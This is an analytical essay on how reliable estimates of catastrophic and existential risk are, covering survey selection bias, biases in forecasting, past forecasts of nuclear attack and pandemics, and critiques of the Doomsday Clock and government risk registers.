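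The organisers warned that their sample probably leaned towards people who already thought these risks deserved dedicated attention. One critic said the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, given them memos by some of the people most central to it, and then presented their poll answers as the views of leaders in the field. He guessed that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He was especially suspicious of the finding that 73% of respondents wanted more resources devoted to preventing people from using AI to seize power, because several widely read memos had recommended this.

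An organiser accepted that the group was selected, which he considered fair for an event about existential risk. But he doubted the memos had much influence. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading any. He also thought the results showed a wide range of views.

This addresses the complaint about the memos better than the one about invitations. Answers ranging from 5% to 95% are not a consensus, but people who would have said 0.1% seem to have been missing. Another commenter suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the fiercest critics from each school of thought, and guessed that the Summit would get a middling score.

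Self-selection can be just as strong when anyone may attend. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered both before and after the talk. Beforehand, they gave a mean probability of 50.5% that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Those who knew the subject well didn't start out significantly more or less worried than those who knew little, so prior knowledge doesn't explain the high figure. Apart from the question's wording and format, the most likely explanation is that people chose to attend a talk about a book with that title.

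A second question allows a cleaner comparison because three groups saw the same statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The surveys took place at different times, and only four of the 89 people in the audience were undergraduates, but the audience's answers would still have been a poor guide to opinion at Harvard.

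### Which estimates get repeated

Someone who concludes that a risk is negligible may see no reason to write about it. Suppose 100 people study a hazard, and 90 conclude that the risk is 0.1% while the other ten put it at 10%. If half of the worried people publish but only one in 30 of the others does, readers will find five estimates of 10% and three of 0.1%. The median published estimate will be 10%, even though 90% of the people who studied the hazard put the risk at 0.1%.

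Readers repeat some published estimates far more than others. Beard and colleagues observe that people often seem to accept one well-known person's judgement more readily than a collective judgement that includes it. Ord's estimate of one in six spread widely in the press, where journalists repeatedly described it as the chance of extinction, as Cremer and Kemp complain. By May 2021, two of Bostrom's papers defining existential risk had 1,046 citations between them. One of the few papers to propose a different framework had 24, but it came out in 2018 and had had less time to be cited.

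Well-known estimates also influence later ones. One participant in the 2022 tournament recalled that perhaps an eighth of his group had used Carlsmith's chain of steps with their own numbers. This influence can lower estimates as well as raise them. Another participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that many of the others had been reluctant to go above Ord's 10% because they saw it as the highest respectable answer.

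### Shared reading and discussion

At the Harvard event, Nate Soares, co-author of both the book and the study, spoke for 13 minutes. A 35-minute conversation followed, in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them.

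| Familiarity with the arguments | Number | Raised their answer | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' answers changed the most. Perhaps they learned something the others already knew, or were easier to sway. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the poll was anonymous. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

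Discussion seems to have much less effect on people who already hold a firm view, such as the participants in Karger and colleagues' tournament. Shared reading may therefore matter most at the start of a career, when a person first encounters the arguments, usually from people who accept them.

When people share sources, their number also exaggerates how much evidence they provide. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the average of n answers is only as reliable as the average of

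n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With 59 people and an illustrative ρ of 0.3, that is about 3.2. Adding another thousand people from the same circle would raise it only to 3.3. Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that people's errors are zero on average. If everyone leans the same way, a larger group just becomes more confident of the wrong answer.

### Pressures towards low estimates

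Experts can also have reasons to give low estimates or none at all. The disease specialists Manheim interviewed wouldn't let him quote them on a pandemic that kills a billion people, and Hellman kept a step in his nuclear calculation to avoid seeming alarmist. Such caution can protect an expert's reputation. An expert who warns of a catastrophe that has a 1% chance of happening has a 99% chance of looking foolish, even if her estimate is exactly right. She also risks no blame for staying silent about a catastrophe that kills everyone.

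People who work with a dangerous technology may have a practical interest in a low estimate, as well as a concern for their reputations. Fouchier, who calculated that his own influenza research was extremely safe, would have had to stop the work if regulators had found it too dangerous. His interest in a low estimate is as good a reason for caution as a campaigner's interest in a high one, though it doesn't make his calculation wrong. Companies seeking approval for a product also benefit from low estimates. But company leaders don't always play down the risk, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement that the Harvard audience was asked about.

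Kestin and Soares note that career choices may bias AI researchers towards low estimates. This can happen even if everyone is honest. Suppose that in a class of 100 AI students, ten put the risk of catastrophe at 50% and 90 put it at 2%, for an average of 6.8%. If half of the worried students decide not to build AI, the average among the rest falls to 4.5%. Some of those who leave may join a safety organisation and raise the average there. Their decisions could then bias a survey of AI developers downwards and a survey of safety researchers upwards.

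Many people also treat an unprecedented event as practically impossible. One of the tournament's superforecasters reportedly said that humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. More commonly, according to another participant, superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. Past false alarms are a fair reason for scepticism, but the absence of a disaster so far is often weaker evidence than it feels. For example, eighty years without a nuclear war would be only about twice as likely with an annual risk of 0.1% as with one of 1%.

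### Cognitive biases

Beard and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's work on biases that distort judgements of global catastrophe, including the availability heuristic, the conjunction fallacy, hindsight bias, scope neglect and overconfidence. Most of these biases can push an estimate up or down.

The availability heuristic can make an engineered pandemic seem likely to someone who reads about them every day, and unlikely to someone who has never lived through anything worse than a bad flu season. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than a more general one that includes it. A story in which a cult recruits a disgruntled virologist, steals a sample and releases it at an airport may sound more convincing than "someone releases a virus", but it is less likely because it is only one of the ways that could happen. This fallacy leads people to overrate hazards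 that make a vivid story and underrate dull or unforeseen ones.

Hindsight bias makes past events seem more predictable than they were. Because the Cuban missile crisis ended peacefully, people may conclude that it was always going to, and so underestimate the chance that the next crisis will lead to war. After a disaster, the same bias can make the warning signs look obvious, so people may trust themselves to notice them next time.

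Scope neglect means responding in much the same way to quantities of very different sizes. It mostly affects how much people care. For example, they may be willing to pay about as much to prevent a million deaths as a billion. But it can also distort probability estimates. A forecaster who gives a 3% chance of catastrophe within ten years and a 4% chance within a hundred may have paid little attention to the time spans, unless she expects most of the danger to come early.

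Overconfidence makes people who think a risk is low give numbers too close to zero, and people who think it is high give numbers too close to 100%. Beard and colleagues add that overconfidence and confirmation bias are especially harmful when an estimate has someone's name attached to it. Averaging many people's answers can cancel out individual biases, but not the biases they all share.

### What can be corrected

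Survey organisers can fix some of these problems with ordinary methods. They can draw names at random from a list, such as everyone who has published on a subject, instead of inviting people they know. They can also follow up people who don't reply. For example, if 200 of 1,000 researchers put a risk at 30% and the other 800 put it at 1%, the true average is 6.8%. If 30% of the worried researchers answer but only 10% of the others do, the survey's average will be 13.4%, nearly twice as high. If the organisers then got answers from everyone in a random sample of the 860 non-respondents, they would expect that sample to average about 5.7%. Weighting the two averages by the numbers of respondents and non-respondents gives 6.8% again.

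Persuading everyone in the follow-up to answer is difficult and expensive. Reporting results separately by subgroup, such as profession, funding source or prior involvement with the subject, is cheaper. This shows whether one kind of respondent accounts for a high or low average, but, as with the AI Impacts surveys, it can't reveal the views of people who ignored the invitation. Organisers can separate the effect of discussion from that of recruitment by recording answers before handing out any reading and randomly assigning some people to read the sceptics first.

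None of these corrections would give us the true risk. Even if a group is selected, its estimate isn't necessarily wrong, because believing that a danger is real is a good reason to study it. Earthquake researchers presumably take earthquakes more seriously than most of us do, and we don't discount their warnings for that reason. The tournament's experts also matched the superforecasters' overall accuracy on short-range questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so their ties to one community don't seem to have made them bad forecasters in general.

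Selection makes a poll of the field less informative. Suppose that 30% of people who study the case for some catastrophe come away worried if the risk is high, and 10% if it is low, and that only the worried ones join the field. A poll of the field will find that everyone is worried in both cases, so it provides no evidence about which is true. A survey of everyone who studied the arguments, including those who found them unconvincing and did other work instead, would easily distinguish the two cases.

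## How accurate were past forecasts of nuclear war and other disasters?

One way to check warnings of catastrophe for bias is to see whether earlier ones came true. Nobody can do this for extinction, but people have predicted smaller disasters since the start of the nuclear age, and many of the dates they gave have passed.

### Nuclear attacks

In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* (1960), the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow told scientists that they had a duty to warn the public. He predicted that without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most. He called it a certainty that some of those bombs would go off within ten years.

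Snow was right about China, which tested a bomb in 1964, but wrong about several other states. No nuclear weapon had exploded by accident or in an attack by 1970. His forecast was conditional, which makes it harder to score. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing except underground. It is debatable whether this was the agreement Snow wanted, because testing continued and the arsenals kept growing.

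His reasoning also better supported a forecast without a deadline. He argued that if enough states made enough bombs, some of the bombs would eventually blow up through accident, folly or madness. An annual risk of 2% would make an explosion 87% likely within a century but only 18% likely within ten years. Even 95% confidence in an explosion within ten years would require an annual risk of about 26%.

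In his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, the political scientist Graham Allison judged that, on the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack on America was more likely than not in the following decade, but none occurred.

Allison was also one of 85 national security experts who answered a survey by Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Lugar sent 132 copies to people whose opinions he respected in late 2004 and early 2005, and didn't intend the survey as a scientific poll (Lugar 2005, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*).

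| Attack somewhere in the world | Within 5 years: mean | Median | Within 10 years: mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 16.4% | 10% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Major biological terrorism with numerous deaths | 19.7% | 10% | 32.6% | 20% |
| Major chemical terrorism with numerous deaths | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% | 15% |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city | 27.1% | 25% | 39.8% | 40% |

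The experts disagreed widely. For a nuclear attack within ten years, one answered zero and four answered 100%. More than 30% of them put the chance of a dirty bomb within ten years between 50% and 60%. A later re-examination, *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024), also found many answers between 50% and 59%. Some of those experts may have meant "I don't know" rather than an even chance.

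By early 2015 there had been no nuclear attack, no dirty bomb on that scale and no major biological attack. It is less clear whether any chemical attack qualified. Insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs containing chlorine in 2007, but the explosions caused most of the deaths, and the survey didn't define "major" or "numerous".

Lugar's experts did worse on how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Their median forecast was four new nuclear states within ten years and six within twenty. The only one known by 2025 is North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006. Only three of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question predicted fewer than two. If new nuclear states appeared independently at an average rate of six every twenty years, the chance of seeing one or none in that time would be about 2%.

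### How little a quiet decade proves

Lugar's experts could have been right about the risk of a nuclear attack even though none happened, because a forecast of 29% implies a 71% chance of a decade without one. We can measure how strongly the absence of an attack counts against a forecast by dividing the chance of no attack under a rival forecast by the chance under the forecast being tested. The table uses a rival forecast of 5%.

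| Forecast of an attack within ten years | Implied chance of a quiet decade | Odds by which the quiet favours the 5% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.06 to 1 |
| 29.2% (Lugar's mean) | 70.8% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 9.5 to 1 |
| 99% | 1% | 95 to 1 |

If we read Allison's "more likely than not" as 50%, someone who thought him and the rival equally credible in 2004 should have been only 66% confident in the rival by 2014, after a decade without an attack. An attack would have favoured Allison by 10 to 1. Snow's forecast did much worse because he claimed to be certain.

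A longer record helps, but slowly. Eighty years without a nuclear war favour an annual risk of 1% over one of 2% by (0.99/0.98)⁸⁰, or about 2.25 to 1. That is weak evidence, though the difference matters a great deal because the two rates compound to 63% and 87% over a century. The same record favours a steady risk of 5% per decade over one of 50% by about 170 to 1. It is therefore strong evidence against a risk that stayed as high as Allison's figure from 1945 onwards, but not against a risk that reached that level only in the decade he forecast.

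The survey's five-year estimates could be valid even if the fifth year was as quiet as the first four. A five-year risk of 10%, spread evenly, leaves only about a 2% risk for the final year. Lugar thought the combined risk of all four kinds of attack might be as high as 50% over five years, and even that would leave only 13%. A post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) misread the quiet period when it suggested, four years after the survey, that 2010 would have to be a very gruesome year for the estimates to be valid.

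### Famine and pandemics

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes the world began. Famines killed millions then, not hundreds of millions, and farmers greatly increased harvests with new varieties of wheat and rice. This failure is much stronger evidence against Ehrlich than a decade without disaster is against Allison, because Ehrlich expressed almost no doubt. Ehrlich also can't claim that his warning prevented the famines, because he had said that they could not be prevented.

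Other warnings came true. In a 2015 talk, Bill Gates said that if anything killed more than 10 million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a highly infectious virus rather than a war. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up, warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million. Covid-19 appeared within months, and the World Health Organization estimates that it directly or indirectly caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

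These warnings correctly identified the danger, but neither included a probability that could be scored. They were also safer predictions than Snow's, because a new pandemic at some point was very likely after the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. The 2008 Oxford conference survey did give a median probability of 60% that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people before 2100. That has already happened, if Covid-19 was natural.

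The same doubt has held up a bet between Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker. In 2002 Rees staked $1,000 on a prediction that by 2020 "bioerror or bioterror will have killed a million people", as quoted from his book in *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet* (Hennessy's View). The later version on the Long Bets website counted "casualties" instead of deaths, and required a single event to cause a million of them within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. Casualties should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, according to the terms quoted in Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other*, which made the bet easier for Rees to win.

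Pinker accepted Rees's bet in 2017, with $400 going to charity. According to their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), Pinker thought any extreme and specific kind of event that had never happened before was unlikely. He also thought few people wanted senseless destruction, and fewer still had the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. Rees replied that one success would be too many if the damage spread worldwide.

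Covid-19 easily passed the threshold, but the bet excluded natural pandemics. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to humans, which would have made Pinker the winner. Pinker and Rees agreed to wait because they couldn't rule out a laboratory leak in Wuhan. By June they suspected the virus's origin might never be settled. In December 2024 the science writer Matt Ridley expected Rees to pay, but thought this would be the wrong result.

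A forecast can still be scored provisionally when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose one person had given Rees's event a 50% chance and another had given it 5%. The first forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.25 either way. The second gets 0.9025 if the virus that causes Covid-19 came from a laboratory and 0.0025 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster has the better expected score unless the chance of a laboratory origin is above 27.5%. People who disagree about the virus's origin may therefore also disagree about which forecast was better.

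### Prevention, vague wording and memory

A warning can turn out to be wrong because people act on it. In 1963 President Kennedy projected that 25 or more countries could acquire nuclear weapons, but only nine had them in 2023. Fears like his helped bring about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Similarly, Lugar had co-founded a programme to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. By his count, it had helped destroy 6,624 nuclear warheads by 2005, and it had helped Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan give up all of theirs.

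If Allison's 50% estimate was right under 2004 conditions and new security measures then halved the rate of attacks, the risk for the decade would have been 29%. The absence of an attack would then be even weaker evidence about whether he was right. But anyone whose prediction fails can claim that it prompted prevention, so the claim needs evidence that people took measures large enough to explain the failure. People who warn of a disaster may also exaggerate to get those measures. In Lugar's survey, 66 of 84 experts said their country spent too little on preventing proliferation, and none said it spent too much.

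Near misses also make past forecasts harder to judge, because a forecaster who predicted a war that almost happened gets the same score as one who predicted a war that was never close.

Many older forecasts can't be scored. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* says that they are often too vague to judge as true or false. Others are precise but depend on information that is secret, unreliable or no longer collected. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of long-range forecasts, but its results were hard to learn from, partly for these reasons.

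Famous forecasts are also a poor sample. People remember Ehrlich because he was so dramatically wrong, and forget the many who said that harvests would probably keep up. After a disaster, they look for someone who predicted it and forget others who sounded just as sure of something else. The share of famous forecasts that failed is therefore a poor guide to how accurate ordinary experts are. A better test would collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes and score all of them.

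### A test over 25 years

In a small test of long-range forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in world politics in 1988 and 1997 which countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which national borders would change. After the last deadline passed in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

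They compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which change occurred. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the second rule has an unfair advantage. The table shows Brier scores, for which lower is better.

| Question | Years ahead | No change | Actual base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
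|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The experts on nuclear weapons only matched the rules in five-year forecasts but clearly beat them in 10-year and 25-year forecasts. They also beat the non-experts, who were mostly specialists in other areas of world politics. Both groups beat the rules in forecasts about borders, but experts on borders did no better than non-experts.

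The experts did better on nuclear weapons mainly because they picked the right countries. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock and colleagues, lists the average 25-year forecasts. Experts gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers, between 71% and 75%, while non-experts gave them 51% to 54%. Adding up the averages for all 23 candidates gives about 3.8 expected new nuclear powers for the experts and about 4.0 for the non-experts, both a little too high. Asking only how many countries would get nuclear weapons, as Lugar did, would therefore have shown hardly any difference between the groups.

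One expert wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise helps most when events have regular causes that outsiders don't already know. A country needs particular technology and motives to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many different local reasons.

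The study shows that some people can forecast some political events 25 years ahead, but it is small. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four proliferation experts, and 34 took part in 1997, including eleven. They spent about a minute on each country, and the proliferation result depends on three countries. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they acknowledge that the period was calm.

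In 1997 they also asked for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, proliferation experts said 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. No one did, so the experts scored better, but 25 years without nuclear use is only about 1.09 times as likely if the probability was 11% as if it was 18%. If someone had used a nuclear weapon by 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the others. The two groups nearly agreed on longer periods, giving 29% and 30% for the next 50 years and 40% and 42% for the next 100. Even if the experts' record made them more trustworthy, preferring their long-range forecasts would hardly change the estimate.

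Tetlock and colleagues suggest using logarithmic scoring instead of Brier scoring for cataclysms. Someone who gave probability p to an event that happens would get a penalty of −ln p. If a nuclear war happened, forecasts of 10% and 0.1% would have similar Brier scores, 0.81 and 0.998, but logarithmic penalties of 2.3 and 6.9. Logarithmic scoring therefore gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a disaster, but it doesn't make years without one more informative. If no war happened, the penalties would be 0.105 and 0.001.

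## What do the Doomsday Clock and other warning scales measure?

The Doomsday Clock, the best-known public warning of global catastrophe, doesn't give a probability, so it can't be scored the way Tetlock and colleagues scored their forecasters. Each January, a panel of experts sets it to a number of minutes or seconds before midnight, which represents catastrophe. Governments and other organisations publish less famous assessments that contain more information, but they rate quite different things.

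### The Clock and its settings

Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. Two years later the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock for its first magazine cover. She put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

Until his death in 1973, the magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided every move of the Clock after talking to scientists and policy experts. The Bulletin's directors then took over, and its Science and Security Board later replaced them in that role. UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained* describes this board as 18 experts in subjects from military history to nuclear science. They meet twice a year and consult colleagues and the Bulletin's sponsors, who include eight Nobel laureates. The table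 shows the main settings.

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | Langsdorf's design |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1960 | 7 minutes | Superpowers avoid direct confrontation |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | US–Soviet dialogue almost stops |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War, cuts in arsenals |
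| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korean test, climate change |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear tensions, climate change |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | The same, with online disinformation |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders fail to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Great-power rivalry, failing cooperation |

The board explained its latest move, made on 27 January 2026, in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). It blamed a "failure of leadership", above all in Russia, China and the United States. Three conflicts involving nuclear powers had threatened to escalate in 2025, and the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons was about to expire. The board also cited record carbon dioxide levels, the Trump administration's opposition to renewable energy, the decline of American public health agencies, and the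 armed forces' growing use of AI. It warned that AI could help people design new pathogens, and that scientists might create "mirror life", microbes that are built from mirror images of natural molecules and might escape the usual limits on their growth. It said the spread of autocracy makes these threats harder to reverse, though it did not consider autocracy an existential threat in itself.

The Clock still stood at 85 seconds in October 2026. The next announcement is due in January 2027.

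### What a second means

Nobody has defined how much risk a minute or a second on the Doomsday Clock represents, and different ways of converting its settings into probabilities give very different results. If risk is inversely proportional to the time left, the world of 2026, at 85 seconds to midnight, is 12 times as dangerous as the world of 1991, at 17 minutes. If risk is instead the share of the hour that has passed, it was 72% in 1991 and 98% in 2026, about 1.4 times as high. The Clock also doesn't specify a period, so a reader can't tell whether the danger concerns the next year or the next century.

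Rachel Bronson, who then ran the Bulletin, explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that the board sets the time by judging whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in previous years, not by calculating it from data. Each setting therefore depends on the one before, and the first was chosen for graphic design reasons. Comparisons across decades are even less reliable, because different people made the judgements. The board nevertheless declared in 2020 that the world was more dangerous than it had ever been, even at the height of the Cold War.

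The Clock also covers more hazards than it did before 2007, when it was about nuclear war. The Bulletin then added climate change and dangers from the life sciences and other new technologies. Adding hazards can move the hands forward even if the world is getting safer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the annual risk of nuclear war falls from 1% to 0.7%, while the added hazards pose a steady 0.5% risk throughout. The total risk from all these hazards falls from 1.5% to 1.2%, but the risk from the hazards the Clock covers rises from 1% to 1.2%.

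Midnight also has no clear meaning for some of the newer hazards. A nuclear war would divide history into before and after, but Bronson told another interviewer that this line is much harder to draw for climate change. People may pass a climate tipping point years before they feel the effects.

Finally, the board has little room left to move the Clock forward. In 1949 Rabinowitch moved the hands by four minutes, nearly three times what now remains. The Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that the Bulletin now counts in seconds instead of minutes. In 2025 it moved the Clock by one second and told readers to take even that as a sign of extreme danger. If the board repeated its 2026 move of four seconds every year, the Clock would reach midnight in the late 2040s. The board could avoid this by taking ever smaller steps,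 but readers would have even more trouble telling what a step meant.

### The crisis the Clock missed

Rabinowitch set the Clock to seven minutes to midnight in 1960 because the superpowers seemed to be avoiding direct confrontation, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 didn't move it. At the height of the crisis, the chemist Harrison Brown wrote in an editorial for the Bulletin, "Midnight is upon us" (quoted in Slashdot's *Doomsday Clock Panel To Set Risk of Global Catastrophe*). The next change came in 1963, when the test ban treaty moved the hands back to 12 minutes. Anyone who knew only the settings would think that danger fell steadily in the early 1960s.

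UnHerd's *its time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020) criticizes the Clock by citing Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis. If his lower figure of one in three was right, those 13 days carried as much risk as 40 years at 1% a year. An indicator updated once a year or less often can miss most of the risk if the risk comes in short bursts.

Rabinowitch meant the Clock to show lasting changes in the level of danger, not every turn in the struggle between the powers. By that standard the 1963 setting is defensible, since the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments into cooperating. The 1960 setting looks harder to defend, because the chance of a future crisis is part of the lasting danger, and the worst crisis of the Cold War came two years after he had moved the hands back by five minutes. One crisis can't prove that his judgement was wrong,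 but it hardly supports using the Clock as a guide.

The Bulletin can also move the Clock at any time. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the board did not move it, and Bronson explained that the board had already taken the rising tensions into account. The following January, the board moved the hands forward by ten seconds, largely because of the war. By then, Samotsvety's forecasters had published two sets of probabilities for the same danger, one within weeks of the invasion.

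### The Bulletin's defence

Most of these objections treat the Clock as a measuring instrument, which the Bulletin says it isn't. The Bulletin's president, Alexandra Bell, describes the Clock in The Korea Times' *The Bulletin warns of global risks after Miwon Peace Prize win* (2026) as an assessment of present conditions and a warning that people can still act, not a prediction. In Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, a Bulletin representative concedes that setting the Clock is uncomfortable for the experts. They have to compare nuclear weapons, climate change and laboratory security, though no one person understands all three, and put aside all nuance to say whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same. The result gives the public something to talk about.

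This is a reasonable defence of the Clock as publicity. Few people would read a long report on arms control, but many hear about the Clock, and its annual announcement gives journalists a reason to ask about treaties they would otherwise ignore. It also means that readers can learn something only from the direction in which the Clock moves, not from the number of seconds.

Even the direction of the clock's moves has become less informative. By my count, the Bulletin moved the hands away from midnight in seven of the 14 changes up to 1991 but in only one of the 13 since. The world may have grown more dangerous at almost every step, but the board also wants to spur people to action and has added hazards to its list, and either could produce the same pattern.

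Some people claim more for the Clock than the Bulletin does. Ban Ki-moon, the former UN secretary-general, called it "a global benchmark for existential risk" in September 2026, but the Clock can't provide a standard to measure risk against.

### The UK National Risk Register

The British government's National Risk Register is the public version of an internal assessment. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst case", a severe but plausible version of the event, and estimate how likely it is over the next five years, or two years for malicious acts such as terrorism. They also score its impact on the United Kingdom, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services. The table shows the bands for likelihood and for deaths, which are one part of the impact score.

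| Level | Likelihood | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 |

Each step multiplies the likelihood or the number of deaths by about five. A risk that is one level less likely but one level deadlier than another has roughly the same expected deaths, so officials can compare a flood with a train crash, which they can't do with the Clock.

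The comparison fails for the most severe risks because the highest band has no upper limit. The 2023 register's worst case for a pandemic included up to 840,000 deaths, but the score for deaths would have been the same for 1,001 deaths or for human extinction.

The lowest band of the likelihood scale is also coarse. Its upper limit, a 0.2% risk over five years, is equivalent to about 4% over a century if the risk stays constant. Ord's estimate of one in 30 for engineered pandemics would fall in this band, and so would risks a fortieth as large.

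According to Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, the internal assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than one in 100,000 a year. Ord's estimate for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war, one in 1,000 per century, is right at that limit, and his estimate for supervolcanoes is a tenth of it. The assessment would exclude an event just below the limit that killed all 69 million people in Britain, even though it would account for almost 690 expected deaths a year. The register would include an event with a 5% chance over five years of killing 1,000 people, which would account for about ten.

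Officials set such limits because a department can't prepare for everything. But a single worst case can mislead planners even when the hazard is near the top of the list. Pandemic influenza led the register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that when a pandemic came, the preparations hadn't allowed for people who spread a disease without symptoms. An official review later recommended planning for a wider range of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues would go further and have governments identify abilities that would help in many possible futures, regardless of how likely each one is, such as detecting a runaway AI system or shutting it down.

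### The Global Risks Report

The World Economic Forum bases its *Global Risks Report* on a survey of more than 1,300 people in business, government, universities and other organisations. They rate how severe the impact of each of 33 risks is likely to be, from 1 to 7, over the next two years and the next ten. The Forum then ranks the risks by average rating. In the 2026 report, "geoeconomic confrontation", which includes sanctions and trade wars, ranked first for the next two years, and extreme weather ranked first for the next ten. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th for the next two years and fifth for the next ten.

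These rankings show what worries influential people and how their worries differ between the near and more distant future, but not how likely anything is. The Forum used to ask about likelihood and impact separately. Under the present question, each respondent decides how to rate a disaster that would be terrible but probably won't happen. If one gives it a 7 because of the damage it would do and another gives it a 2 because she doesn't expect it, their average of 4.5 measures neither the damage nor the probability.

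The scale also compresses the differences between risks. A risk rated 6 isn't twice as bad as one rated 3, and even extinction can't score more than 7. A risk can also rise in the ranking without having grown. If respondents give AI the same rating as the year before but have become less worried about inflation, AI can move up.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the US Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) carried it out at RAND. The law, as quoted by Pielke (2024) in *Global Existential Risks*, defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, which is narrower than Bostrom's definition. It counts an event as a global catastrophe if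 it would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide.

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. According to the publisher's description, it estimates likelihood and consequences only "where feasible". For each hazard, it also sets out the causes, the main uncertainties and whether the risk is likely to change in the next decade. Readers can therefore see where the evidence is thin, whereas numbers alone would make the estimates for asteroids and AI look equally solid. People disagree about whether officials need a number even when the evidence is thin.

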